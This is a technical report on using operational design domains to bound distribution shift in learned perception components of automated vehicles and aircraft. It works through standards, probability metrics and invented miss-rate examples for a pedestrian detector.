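# Using operational design domains to bound distribution shift in learned components

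## Operating limits, shifted data and robust guarantees

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which the makers of an automated system intend it to work, such as certain roads, weather, speeds and times of day. Engineers write ODDs for cars, ships, trains and farm robots. Statisticians have developed guarantees for software fitted to data. These guarantees still hold when the data change, as long as someone states in advance how large the change may be. An ODD might help set that limit, but it cannot do so alone.

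Suppose a car has a pedestrian detector, a neural network that marks people in camera images. The car's ODD permits driving in rain and at night, but the detector was tested mostly on images from dry days. In heavy rain at night, the car is therefore still within its declared limits, even though the detector is receiving a different mix of images from the one it was tested on.

Suppose, ignoring night, that the detector misses 1% of pedestrians in dry conditions and 20% in rain. If 5% of the test encounters took place in rain, the reported miss rate is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.95%. On a route where 25% of encounters take place in rain, the same detector misses 0.75 × 1% + 0.25 × 20% = 5.75%. The miss rate nearly triples solely because a larger share of encounters takes place in rain.

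Real systems show gaps of this kind. In *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark* (2022), the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compared cars with and without automatic braking for pedestrians. Pedestrian crash rates were 27% lower with the system across all light conditions, but there was no difference at night on roads without streetlights. These figures are for whole cars, so they do not isolate the detector's effect. The US motoring organisation AAA has since found that night-time impact avoidance rose from zero in 2019 to 60% in 2025, according to AASHTO Journal's *AAA: Pedestrian Safety Systems for Vehicles Improving*. For rain, *A Cost-Effective and Climate-Resilient Air Pressure System for Rain Effect Reduction* (2026) describes a small camera test in which the pedestrian detection rate fell from 100% without rain to 8.3% in rain. An air-pressure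 device designed to reduce the rain's effect on the camera raised the rate to 41.6%. The test averaged over ten-second intervals, so the exact percentages should be given little weight, but the drop is too large to be explained by noise.

### Terms

The detector is a *learned component*, a part of a system whose behaviour engineers fit to data instead of specifying with rules. A *distribution* assigns a probability to each input the component might receive, and *distribution shift* is any difference between the distribution behind the test data and the one in operation. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) distinguishes several forms. In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between input and correct label stays the same, as when a vision model trained on daytime images is used at night. In a label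 shift, the mix of labels changes, and in a concept shift, the correct label for a given input changes. Rain and darkness mainly cause covariate shift, because they change how a pedestrian looks but not the correct label.

*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) uses the definition of an operational design domain (ODD) in SAE J3016, the Society of Automotive Engineers' vocabulary of driving automation. An ODD consists of the "operating conditions under which a given driving automation system", or one of its features, "is specifically designed to function". The standard's examples are restrictions of environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road characteristics. The definition describes design intent and contains no failure rate or frequencies. An ODD therefore differs from the *operational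 domain*, which is the set of conditions that actually occur, whether or not anyone declared them.

Distribution shift does not always worsen performance. *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports results for a sign detector over more than 2,500 hours of driving. The detector missed 0.67% of signs by day and 0.17% at night, and it missed fewer in moderate rain (0.34%) and heavy snow (0.27%) than in clear weather (0.52%). The paper partly attributes the difference between day and night to daylight revealing cluttered backgrounds, against which worn signs disappear, and to higher daytime speeds, which left less time to observe each sign. Because light and speed changed together, the comparison does not isolate the effect of darkness, but the results do show that dry daylight is not always the easiest condition.

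### A probability with an assumption attached

To get from the detector's miss rate to a claim about whether the car stops, engineers usually split the car into a perception part, which turns images into estimates such as the distance to a pedestrian, and a control part, which turns those estimates into braking. For each part, they write down what they assume about its inputs and what they guarantee about its outputs. If the guarantee on perception meets the assumption of control, the two together yield a claim about the whole car.

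*ScenicProver* (2025), a framework for verifying systems with learned parts, formalizes this idea. A *contract* is a pair (A, G) of logical formulas, the assumption and the guarantee. A run satisfies the contract if A implies G, and the probability of satisfying it depends on a distribution over runs. An implication with a false premise is true, so a run in which the assumption fails counts as a success. For example, a run in the rain satisfies a contract that assumes dry weather, even if the vehicle hits a pedestrian.

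A *perception contract* applies the idea to the camera and its network. For each true state of the world, it gives a set of estimates that perception may return. For example, if a pedestrian is 20 metres away, the estimate may be anything from 18 to 23 metres. The proof about the controller uses only that set, so a separate check must show that the network's estimates stay within it throughout a stated range of environments. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) does this by checking input and output data, because the network depends on its surroundings in too complicated a way for a proof. The assumption therefore rests on a sample and depends on where that sample was collected.

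In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) treat the environment as a distribution E from which each sensor reading draws some randomness. For each state of the system, they count how often the perception component returns each possible estimate and put a confidence interval around each frequency. A model checker then searches for the worst probabilities inside those intervals. The resulting guarantee is that, with confidence 1 − α in the data, the chance of a safe run is at least 1 − β. Both the confidence level and the safety probability are defined with respect to E. In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) build the same type of interval model for automatic braking, using the object detector YOLO11 in a driving simulator.

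In one experiment, Peper and colleagues simulated an agent that must come within 2 units of a target without hitting a barrier, using noisy estimates of the target's position. The verified chance of success was at least 0.58, and the agent succeeded in every run in the original environment. When the researchers added a constant offset to the estimates, the success rate fell to 50.5% at an offset of 2.45 and 2.5% at 3.00. These results don't contradict the theorem, because the offset violated its premise. The researchers left out offsets between 0 and 2.45, which they could not classify clearly, and counted an environment as shifted only if its success rate fell clearly below the verified range. The experiment therefore shows how steeply success can fall, but not how small a shift is enough to cause trouble.

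One repair is to collect fresh data in the new environment and compute the probability that it still fits the old model, as Peper and colleagues do. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) describes another, in which an expert names a finite list of conditions, such as bright and dark, and supplies data for each, and the method builds a separate model of perception for each condition. Both repairs need data from the place where the system will run, but a manufacturer deciding whether to release a car into the rain would like a guarantee that already allows for some change.

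### Ambiguity sets and three distances

One way to get such a guarantee is to prove it for many distributions at once. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, survey the mathematics. An *ambiguity set* is a family of distributions, any of which might be the true one, and a robust guarantee must hold for the worst of them. Chen and Paschalidis (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Learning*, write the most common kind as a ball:

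Ω = { Q : D(Q, P₀) ≤ ε }

Here P₀ is a reference distribution, usually the observed sample with equal weight on each item. D measures the distance between two distributions, and ε is the *radius*. A larger radius covers more changes and gives a weaker guarantee.

Most of the theory on choosing ε concerns sampling error. With enough data, a suitable ball contains, with high confidence, the distribution that produced the data, and its radius can shrink towards zero as the data accumulate. This theory doesn't address the pedestrian detector's shift from dry days to rain. A billion more images of dry days would justify a smaller radius and leave rainy conditions further outside the ball, so the radius needs a different justification.

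The shifts covered by a given radius also depend on D, and the three usual choices of D can give very different results. The table compares them on made-up distributions of rain rate, in millimetres per hour.

| Test data | Operation | Total variation | Kullback-Leibler | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of the time at 4 mm/h, otherwise dry | 25% at 4 mm/h, otherwise dry | 0.20 | 0.225 | 0.8 mm/h |
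| 5% at 40 mm/h, otherwise dry | 25% at 40 mm/h, otherwise dry | 0.20 | 0.225 | 8 mm/h |
| Always dry | 25% at 4 mm/h, otherwise dry | 0.25 | infinite | 1 mm/h |
| Always 4 mm/h | Always 4.1 mm/h | 1 | infinite | 0.1 mm/h |

*Total variation* is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. In the first row that event is rain, and the difference is 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.20. A missed pedestrian is also an event, so a total variation radius limits how much the miss rate can change. The invented detector missed 1.95% of pedestrians in testing. With a radius of 0.20, the guarantee is only that the rate will not exceed 21.95%, while the true rate after the shift is 5.75%. The guarantee is correct but very loose because it covers the case where every added encounter ends in a miss.

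*Kullback-Leibler divergence* averages the logarithm of the ratio between two sets of probabilities. For the first row it is 0.25 × ln(0.25/0.05) + 0.75 × ln(0.75/0.95) ≈ 0.225. It is not a true distance, because swapping the two distributions gives about 0.144. If something happens in operation that never happened in the tests, the ratio has a zero denominator and the divergence is infinite, as in the third row. Chen and Paschalidis point out that a ball of this type around a sample contains no distribution that puts probability on unseen points. This makes the measure unusable for raw camera images, because hardly any image recurs pixel for pixel. It makes more sense for coarse categories such as "rain" and "dry", but only if the tests included every category.

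*Wasserstein distance* treats the two distributions as piles of sand and measures the least work needed to reshape one into the other, where work is the amount of sand times the distance it travels. In the first row, 0.20 of the sand must move by 4 mm/h, so the distance is 0.8 mm/h. This is the only one of the measures that places ordinary rain at 4 mm/h far from a cloudburst at 40 mm/h but close to rain at 4.1 mm/h. Its radius has units, here millimetres per hour, so someone must specify how fast failures rise per unit. Kuhn and colleagues give the simplest rule, which is that if the loss changes by at most L per unit of distance, the worst case in the ball is at most the expected loss under P₀ plus L times the radius. No small L satisfies this condition for a detector that works up to some rain rate and then abruptly stops working.

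### From a set of conditions to a distance

In any of the standard formats, an ODD describes a set of permitted conditions, such as rain up to some rate, certain roads and speeds up to a limit. It doesn't specify the radius that a robust guarantee needs, which is the maximum distance between the operating distribution and the test distribution. Two operators could run the same car under the same ODD, one in a desert city and one on a wet coast, and face very different distances. Assuming the worst case the ODD permits gives a bound too loose to be useful. An ODD that permits rain also permits a month of constant rain. The total variation distance from a test with 5% rain is then 0.95, and the guaranteed miss rate for the invented detector is 96.95%, though its actual miss rate in constant rain would be 20%. An engineer must therefore add information to the declared conditions to get a radius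 that is both defensible and small enough to be useful.

To bound distribution shift, an operational design domain (ODD) needs four additions. The first is the *exposure distribution*, which is how often each permitted condition occurs in operation. The second is a link from conditions to sensor data, because an ODD lists conditions such as rain, while the detector receives pixels. Abrecht and colleagues distinguish the ODD distribution, which people describe in words such as weather and road type, from the sensor data distribution, which also changes when a camera ages or a different model replaces it. The same rain gives different images through a wet lens and a clear one. The third addition is evidence that the tests reached the listed conditions. Hodge and colleagues describe regions that lie inside the ODD but outside what the model has learned, such as a rare traffic sign that appears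 in only a handful of training images. The fourth addition is an account of what the list omits. Abrecht and colleagues consider it practically impossible to determine every relevant property of the open world, and a change in an omitted property can alter the images while every declared condition stays fixed. When AAA's researchers dressed pedestrians in the high-visibility clothing that roadside assistance crews wear, the results at night ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection. Limits on rain, light or speed would not have shown that this clothing needed testing.

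## How operating limits are written down

A manufacturer writes an ODD to state what its vehicle can handle, and a city council may write one to state what it wants to buy. Both can use the vocabulary in *Road Vehicles* (ISO 34503, 2023), a standard for cars that drive themselves under limited conditions. It sorts those conditions into three groups. Scenery elements are fixed features such as roads, junctions, bridges and signs. Environmental conditions cover weather, airborne particles, light and radio connectivity. Dynamic elements are other traffic and the car itself.

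Each group divides into finer entries, and whoever writes an ODD chooses how much detail to give. Leaving out detail widens the ODD, because permitting an entry permits everything under it. An ODD that permits "rainfall" without further detail also permits a cloudburst. If a car can handle only light rain, below 2.5 mm/h, its ODD has to state that limit.

The British specification PAS 1883 preceded and influenced the international standard. *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (Khastgir, 2020) set out the same three groups and suggested numerical bands for several conditions. The British Standards Institution (BSI) has since turned PAS 1883 into a guide to ISO 34503. *Operational design domain. Implementation of BS ISO 34503:2023. Guide* (BSI, 2025) leaves out superseded material, expands the advice on phrasing an ODD, and adds entries for vehicle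 types and vulnerable road users.

Authors can also write operating limits in OpenODD, a file format that software can read. ASAM (2025), an association of carmakers and their suppliers, released version 1.0.0 on 3 April 2025. The file can be a spreadsheet, structured plain text (YAML) or code in a programming language for driving scenarios, and tools can translate between these forms.

### A short example

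The table gives a short ODD for the car with the pedestrian detector. The bands come from the 2020 edition of PAS 1883, and the speed rule comes from an example in ISO 34503.

| Condition parameter | Permitted | Bands |
|---|---|---|
| Road type | Distributor and minor roads | Motorway, radial, distributor, minor, slip road, parking, shared space |
| Rain rate | Up to 7.6 mm/h, averaged over one minute | Light below 2.5 mm/h; moderate to 7.6; heavy to 50; violent to 100; cloudburst above 100 |
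| Visibility | At least 500 m | For snow only: light above 1 km; moderate 0.5 to 1 km; heavy below 0.5 km |
| Illuminance | Any | Day above 2,000 lux; low ambient light 1 to 2,000 lux; night below 1 lux |
| Speed | Up to 70 km/h when dry, 40 km/h in rain | None |

Visibility here means the meteorological optical range, the distance over which air reduces a beam of lamplight to 5% of its original strength. The 2020 edition has no bands for fog, so the example uses the threshold for heavy snow. These numbers are conventions, and PAS 1883 allows other rain bands. An example in an earlier ASAM OpenODD concept paper starts heavy rain at 5 mm/h. PAS 1883 gives the speed rule with the same numbers in miles per hour, so the rule clearly isn't a finding about how fast a car can safely drive in rain.

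A single band can also cover very different conditions. "Low ambient light" spans a 2,000-fold range of brightness. A rain limit means little without an averaging time, so PAS 1883 requires a stated measurement period and area. If rain falls at 30 mm/h for 12 minutes and then stops, the average over the hour is 6 mm/h, which is within the example's limit, but the one-minute average during the shower is almost four times the limit.

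Khastgir includes an ODD from the Capri project's trial at London's Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park, written both as a checklist and in sentences. It permits rain up to 10 mm/h, wind up to 15 m/s, light and moderate snow, and driving by day and night in space shared with pedestrians. The checklist allows snow and standing water on the ground in "small depths only", without a figure. The written sentences allow both and don't mention depth, so they would permit driving in deep standing water that the checklist rules out.

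Let z stand for the full list of measured values. The example ODD then becomes a test that z either passes or fails:

road type is distributor or minor, and rain ≤ 7.6, and visibility ≥ 500, and speed ≤ 70, and (rain = 0 or speed ≤ 40)

A car on a minor road at night, in 4 mm/h of rain with 1,200 m visibility, is within the operating limits at 38 km/h and outside them at 45 km/h. ASAM's concept paper likewise defines the meaning of an operational design domain (ODD) as a rule that assigns "true" or "false" to every possible combination of values.

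*VeriODD* (Rafie, Schindler and Rausch, 2025) automates this test. The tool turns an ODD and a description of the current situation into logical formulas, and a solver looks for values that satisfy all of them. In the paper's parking example, the ODD excludes places on the shoulder of the road that have snow or puddles, and the solver correctly rejects a snow-covered place on the shoulder. But if the description omits the surface, the solver can assume a dry one, and the same place passes. An "inside" result from such a tool is therefore meaningful only if the car has measured every condition that the ODD mentions.

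### Declared, target and current domains

ISO 34503 distinguishes the ODD, which describes the car's design, from several descriptions of its surroundings. The *target operational domain* is the conditions in the place where people intend to use the car, such as a town with foggy mornings and a nearby motorway. The *current operational domain* is the conditions around the car at a given moment, which the car can compare with its ODD as it drives.

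The term *operational domain* has no settled meaning. In ISO 34503 it can be any set of operating conditions, including artificial ones for a test. ASAM's concept paper uses it for the conditions that actually exist in the world, which is the sense used here. Some aviation engineers use it for a written specification of all foreseeable conditions, which can be wrong about the world.

The target domain often includes conditions outside the ODD. In the foggy town, the example car needs a safe way to stop or hand over control when visibility drops below 500 m. ISO 34503 also allows a town to treat its target domain as a requirement and accept only cars whose ODDs cover all of it.

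A guarantee for the pedestrian detector applies to conditions that occur in the town and that the ODD permits. Suppose it rains there 25% of the time, including 3% of the time when the rain exceeds 7.6 mm/h. If the car never drives in that heavier rain and otherwise drives equally often in all weather, rain accounts for 22/97, or about 23%, of its driving time. The ODD's limit excludes the heaviest rain but barely changes the share of driving in rain. Calculating that share requires the town's weather records as well as the ODD.

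### Conditions nobody mentions

The example ODD doesn't mention smoke, so whether the car may drive in it depends on how the definition treats unlisted conditions. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (2025) explains that a *permissive* definition includes everything the author has not excluded, while a *restrictive* definition includes only what the author has listed. The car may therefore drive in smoke only if the definition is permissive. According to *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025), authors using OpenODD can choose one mode for a whole document or set it separately for individual attributes.

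The choice between a permissive and a restrictive ODD can matter more than any single limit. According to ASAM's concept paper, a blank permissive ODD allows every condition in its underlying list of attributes, and a blank restrictive one allows none. The paper also warns against careless permissive definitions, since one that doesn't specify lane width can include lanes 1.5 m wide, which an ordinary car is unlikely to manage.

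Both modes work only on attributes in the underlying list. The concept paper therefore treats an ODD as complete if it places every attribute in a chosen list inside or outside the boundary, although no list can cover everything in the world. A restrictive ODD would keep the car out of smoke, which is on PAS 1883's list. But if the list has no entry for clothing, the ODD would still let the car drive at night among pedestrians in the high-visibility clothing that caused some systems to fail in AAA's tests.

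### A domain for one component

An ODD for a whole vehicle may include conditions that one of its learned components cannot handle. EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, applies the term directly to the component. *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (2024) quotes EASA's definition, which closely follows SAE's definition for cars but replaces the driving system with an "AI/ML constituent". This constituent consists of one or more trained models and the software that prepares their inputs and processes their outputs.

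*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) shows how to derive a model's operating limits from those of an aircraft. It starts with the flight envelope, the permitted combinations of altitude and speed. Speed is given as a Mach number, a multiple of the local speed of sound. A subsystem used during take-off needs only the low, slow part of the envelope. In the paper's example, the subsystem's learned constituent, which contains the model, receives speeds from Mach 0 to 0.4 and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. There is too little data on take-offs below sea level to train a model, so the model itself receives only altitudes from sea level upwards.

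The constituent's domain is now larger than the model's. For example, a take-off from 500 feet below sea level is within the aircraft's and the constituent's limits but outside the model's. Other software in the constituent or subsystem must detect such inputs and send them to an alternative function. Designers can also make a model's domain larger than the system's to add a margin of robustness.

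The specification may also not match how people use the aircraft. Heavy cargo aircraft can exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off, so the actual operating domain might extend to Mach 0.5. Separate ranges can also include combinations that never occur, and engineers would learn nothing about real take-offs by testing them. In this example, Mach 0 at 15,000 feet satisfies both ranges, but Kaakai and colleagues exclude it because no runway exists at that altitude.

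A missing parameter is harder to find. At a given airspeed, warmer air lowers the Mach number because sound travels faster in it. A model that receives only altitude and Mach number may therefore respond as if the aircraft were in different conditions, even though its inputs look normal and lie inside its declared domain. Kaakai and colleagues call such data "novelty" and note that monitoring may not detect it, because engineers who knew how to detect the problem would already have added temperature to the list of parameters.

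For a component that processes images, engineers also have to describe the images themselves. In a railway application described in *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), experts set limits on image brightness and restricted the photographed piece's rotation to 30 degrees either way and its displacement to 5 mm. A limit on outdoor illuminance could not replace the brightness limit, because a photograph's brightness also depends on exposure time and artificial lighting. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) identifies this mismatch between system boundaries and data boundaries as a key challenge, and cites work on camera-based aircraft landing that refines a system's ODD into limits on image characteristics.

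The refined domain can also guide data collection. In *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs*, Rabe proposes dividing an ODD into scenarios, each with a vehicle, surrounding traffic and an environment, such as a city street with at least 500 lux. Developers would then link each scenario to the data points that show it and look for scenarios with too few. The idea is plausible, but its main tests on public driving datasets are still planned. An image can count towards a scenario only if someone has recorded the conditions in which it was taken.

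### Reconstructing a domain from data

All these methods rely on people who know the limits. Where that knowledge is incomplete, engineers can try to infer the limits from operating records. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this from the German Aerospace Center. Its main input is a set of records that engineers have labelled as inside the domain, and they can also supply examples from outside it. Each record is a point x whose coordinates are condition parameters, such as altitude and speed.

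The method first sets aside some of the inside records for a later step. It then merges records that the measuring equipment cannot tell apart and places a smooth bump, or *kernel*, around each remaining point. The bump's height, αᵢ(x), is 1 at the recorded point and falls towards 0 with distance. Its width depends on the gaps between neighbouring records. Isolated points get narrow bumps, so one unusual flight doesn't bring a large unexplored region into the domain. The method combines the bumps into a single score:

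α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

If two bumps each have a height of 0.6 at some point and the others are negligible there, the score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84. If a known outside example scores too high, the method repeatedly shrinks the bump that contributes most to its score. Finally, it uses the records set aside at the start to choose a threshold, and every point scoring at or above the threshold counts as inside. If the engineers accept 10% false exclusions, a new inside record drawn in the same way as the set-aside records has at most a 10% chance of scoring below the threshold.

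Christensen and colleagues compared the kernel method with the *convex hull*, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains all the records. They scored each estimate by dividing the area it shared with the true domain by the total area covered by either. On an artificial banana-shaped domain, the kernel method scored 0.775 and the hull 0.338. On a ring, the two scored almost the same, 0.892 and 0.898, even though the hull filled in the hole. On a five-dimensional domain with sparse data, the kernel method scored at most 0.029 with its standard width rule and a fixed threshold of 0.5.

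The aviation test used preliminary versions of a new collision-avoidance system, with 622,110 recorded states for vertical manoeuvres and 385,925 for horizontal ones. At every threshold, more than 99% of the states that the method accepted were inside the known domain. But at the threshold meant to wrongly exclude at most 10% of the states inside the domain, it accepted only 59% of those in the vertical test and 46% in the horizontal one. The recordings had missed large parts of the domain, while half the test states came from across the full permitted ranges and slightly beyond. The 10% limit holds only for new states that resemble the recorded ones, so the method is itself vulnerable to distribution shift.

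In a separate experiment, the researchers removed a region from the vertical domain and tested points inside it. The convex hull wrongly accepted 54.7% of them, and the kernel method 4.2%. Adding examples from the region as outside records reduced the error to 0.55%, but this required someone to know already that the region was outside the domain. The method cannot detect that a condition is unsafe if the records include it as normal operation. Christensen and colleagues leave safety to separate work under standards such as ISO 21448 and UL 4600. They also did not test wrongly labelled records or a shift between development and operation.

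### Membership without frequency

A reconstructed domain contains little more information about frequency than a written one. A condition the aircraft met a thousand times gets the same bump as one it met once, because the method merges repetitions. Frequency affects only the threshold, through the records set aside at the start. The score measures closeness to recorded conditions, so a score of 0.84 is neither the probability of meeting a condition nor the probability that the component will fail in it.

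Written formats can include frequencies, but someone must still collect the weather or traffic records needed to estimate them. ASAM's concept paper makes probabilities an optional part of the language, and data scientists are expected to use an ODD when they estimate how often a scenario occurs. Kaakai and colleagues include the distribution of occurrences in a domain's description "when relevant".

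An ODD also gives little information about how conditions affect a sensor. Khastgir notes that "visibility" describes human sight and applies directly only to sensors that use visible light. At other wavelengths, the effect of fog depends on the size and composition of its particles. Similarly, the effect of rain on a vehicle's systems may depend on drop size as well as the total amount of water, so two showers at 4 mm/h can pass the same membership test and give the detector quite different images.

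## Deriving a radius from declared limits

A radius has to allow for changes in how often each condition occurs and in how the camera records it. A short derivation separates these two kinds of change and shows how much of the radius an engineer can calculate from the declared limits.

### Two sources of shift

We can model each test encounter with a pedestrian as two random draws. The conditions z, such as rain rate, light and speed, come from a distribution μ. The camera image x then comes from K(x|z), the distribution of images the camera records under those conditions. Each image carries its correct label, so whether the detector misses a pedestrian depends only on x. In operation, the conditions come from the exposure distribution ν and the images from K'(x|z). K' may differ from K because the lens is dirty, the camera has aged or pedestrians wear different clothes. This model follows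 Abrecht and colleagues' distinction between the ODD distribution and the sensor data distribution.

Let P be the resulting distribution of images in testing and Q the one in operation. The radius must be at least the distance between them. We can bound that distance by changing the camera and the conditions one at a time. Let M be the distribution of images that the test camera would record under operating conditions, with z drawn from ν and x from K. The distance from Q to P is at most the distance from Q to M plus the distance from M to P.

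M and P share a camera and differ only in how often each condition occurs. *On choosing and bounding probability metrics* (Gibbs and Su, 2002) describes total variation as the smallest probability, over all ways of pairing draws from two distributions, that the paired draws differ. If each operating encounter is paired with a test encounter so that their conditions agree as often as possible, the conditions differ with probability TV(ν, μ). When the conditions agree, both encounters can have the same image because the camera is the same, so the images differ with probability at most TV(ν, μ).

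Q and M share their conditions and differ only in what the camera records. For a fixed z, the best pairing gives different images with probability TV(K'(·|z), K(·|z)). Averaging this over the operating conditions and adding the two parts gives

TV(Q, P) ≤ TV(ν, μ) + average over ν of TV(K'(·|z), K(·|z))

TV(ν, μ) is the *exposure shift*. The average is the *residual shift*, the change in sensor data that remains when every declared condition parameter stays fixed.

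The same argument works for the Wasserstein distance, written W1, which is the smallest average distance between paired draws. *Perturbations of Markov Chains* (2024) notes that total variation is the special case in which any two different points are a distance of 1 apart. The general case needs one more number, L, which bounds how fast images change with conditions. If two conditions a distance d apart always give image distributions at most L × d apart, then

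W1(Q, P) ≤ L × W1(ν, μ) + average over ν of W1(K'(·|z), K(·|z))

Both steps appear in *Perturbation theory for Markov chains via Wasserstein distance* (Rudolf and Schweizer, 2015). A Markov chain is a random process in which each state depends only on the one before. Rudolf and Schweizer bound how far an approximate chain can drift from an exact one when both the starting distribution and the rule for moving between states differ. Here, the starting distribution corresponds to the weather and the rule to the camera. Their chains apply the rule many times and a camera applies it once, so the formula above is simpler than theirs. Their total variation is also twice the one used here, which matters when reusing their constants.

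In an invented example, the distance between two images is the average change per pixel, on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. Suppose each extra millimetre of rain per hour changes the images by at most 0.5 levels, so L = 0.5. If rain at 4 mm/h goes from 5% to 25% of the time, W1(ν, μ) is 0.8 mm/h, which adds 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 levels to the radius. If a dirty lens changes the images by another 1.2 levels at any given rain rate, the radius is 0.4 + 1.2 = 1.6 levels, and three quarters of it comes from the lens, which the ODD leaves out.

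Going through the test camera gives the engineers an L that they can measure. The derivation could also have gone through the images that the deployed camera would record under test conditions, but L would then describe the deployed camera, which the engineers may not have yet.

### From a distance to a miss rate

An engineer ultimately needs a miss rate. A total variation distance directly limits the rise in that rate, but to use a Wasserstein distance, the engineer also needs the rule from Kuhn and colleagues, which requires a limit on how fast the loss rises per unit of distance. We call that limit S because L already describes the camera.

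On raw images, S is usually infinite, because a detection either succeeds or fails and a tiny change in one image can turn success into failure. The *conditional risk* r(z), the miss rate under conditions z, is easier to work with because it averages over many images and can rise smoothly with rain. If r(z) rises by at most S for each millimetre of rain per hour, the exposure shift adds at most S × W1(ν, μ) to the miss rate. This bound doesn't require measuring distances between images.

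For some controllers, engineers can calculate the sensitivity from a model of the system. *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control* (Herceg and Antunes, 2026) bounds how much performance a learned controller loses when its environment shifts by a given Wasserstein distance. The bound depends on the operator norm of the closed-loop map, which is the largest factor by which the controlled system can amplify a disturbance. The calculation is tractable for linear systems whose behaviour doesn't change over time. A deep network that processes camera images is far from linear, so engineers have to estimate r(z) from tests.

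### What the limits give on their own

Suppose the engineers know the ODD and the test data but don't know how often each condition will occur. The exposure shift can then be as large as the domain allows. Gibbs and Su show that the Wasserstein distance between two distributions on a bounded set is at most the set's *diameter*, the largest distance between any two of its points. For an ODD that permits rain up to 7.6 mm/h, the diameter is 7.6 mm/h.

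Knowing the test data lowers this figure only slightly. If 5% of the tests took place at 4 mm/h and the rest in dry weather, the permitted exposure farthest from the tests is constant rain at 7.6 mm/h, at a distance of 0.95 × 7.6 + 0.05 × 3.6 = 7.4 mm/h. That is about nine times the 0.8 mm/h in the example above, where rain at 4 mm/h became five times as common.

An ODD with several parameters has a diameter only once someone has chosen a common scale for them. The earlier example ODD permits any visibility of at least 500 m, with no upper limit, so its diameter in metres is infinite. Engineers can instead use the reciprocal of visibility, which runs from 0 in perfectly clear air to 0.002 per metre at the limit. They must still decide how many millimetres of rain per hour count as much as a halving of the light, and the ODD gives no basis for choosing. Chen and Paschalidis describe ways to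 build a distance from data, such as standardising each variable and then weighting it. One method learns weights that make the distance between two conditions large when performance differs a lot between them. Using it for the pedestrian detector requires knowing in advance how rain and darkness affect the detector.

In total variation, limits alone are even less informative. If operation takes place entirely in conditions that made up a share s of the tests, the exposure shift is 1 − s. For operation at a single exact rain rate, s is close to zero, so the shift is close to 1. Gibbs and Su point out that the distance between a discrete and a continuous distribution is always 1. Rounding a rain gauge's readings to 0.1 mm/h therefore puts them at the maximum distance from the unrounded readings. *Quantitative bounds for Markov chain convergence* (2011) gives an example in which both distributions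 are continuous. It compares the uniform distribution on [0, 1] with one whose density ripples around a constant value. As the ripples get finer, the Wasserstein distance between the two shrinks to zero, but the total variation distance stays at about 0.32. Engineers who use total variation should therefore first group the conditions into cells, such as "rain, night".

The Kullback-Leibler divergence is still infinite if operation includes a cell that the tests never covered. If every cell appears in the tests and the rarest makes up 5% of them, the divergence is at most ln(1/0.05), or about 3.0. Gibbs and Su give a standard inequality that converts this into a total variation distance of at most √(3.0/2), or about 1.22. This bound adds no information because total variation never exceeds 1.

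Engineers who know only the limits do better to bound the conditional risk directly than to use a distance. If the residual shift is zero, the miss rate in operation is an average of r(z) over ν, so it cannot exceed the highest conditional risk in the domain. No tighter bound is possible without more information, because an operator who drove only in the worst permitted conditions would comply with the ODD and experience exactly that miss rate. An ODD without frequencies is like the set of possible values that *robust optimization* uses in place of probabilities. Kuhn and colleagues describe this method, which optimizes for the worst case in the set, and add that it can be overly conservative because it treats every value in the set equally.

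### An example with four cells

The following example uses new, invented figures for the pedestrian detector. The last column gives the worst operating shares within 0.15 of the test shares in total variation.

| Cell | Share of test encounters | Miss rate | Worst operating share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, day | 0.70 | 1% | 0.55 |
| Rain, day | 0.10 | 3% | 0.10 |
| Dry, night | 0.15 | 4% | 0.15 |
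| Rain, night | 0.05 | 12% | 0.20 |

The average miss rate in testing is 0.70 × 1% + 0.10 × 3% + 0.15 × 4% + 0.05 × 12% = 2.2%. What the engineers can guarantee in operation depends on what else they know.

| Information available | Guaranteed miss rate |
|---|---|
| Limits and the miss rate in each cell, with no residual shift | 12% |
| The same, with exposure within 0.15 of the test shares | 3.85% |
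| The same, with a residual shift of up to 0.02 | 5.85% |
| Only the average miss rate, and that the images in operation are within 0.15 of the test images | 17.2% |

The declared limits alone allow every encounter to take place on a rainy night, so they guarantee only that the miss rate is at most 12%. If the exposure shift is at most 0.15, then in the worst case 15% of encounters move from the safest cell to the most dangerous one. Each of these encounters becomes 11 percentage points more likely to end in a miss, so the average miss rate rises by 0.15 × 11 = 1.65 points, to 3.85%.

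The 17.2% comes from a generic total variation ball, which adds the whole 15% radius to the tested rate of 2.2%. It is higher than the miss rate in the worst cell because the ball includes distributions that no permitted weather could produce. An engineer who has tested every cell can rule these out, as long as the residual shift is zero. The declared domain then limits the miss rate to at most 12%, whatever the radius of the ball.

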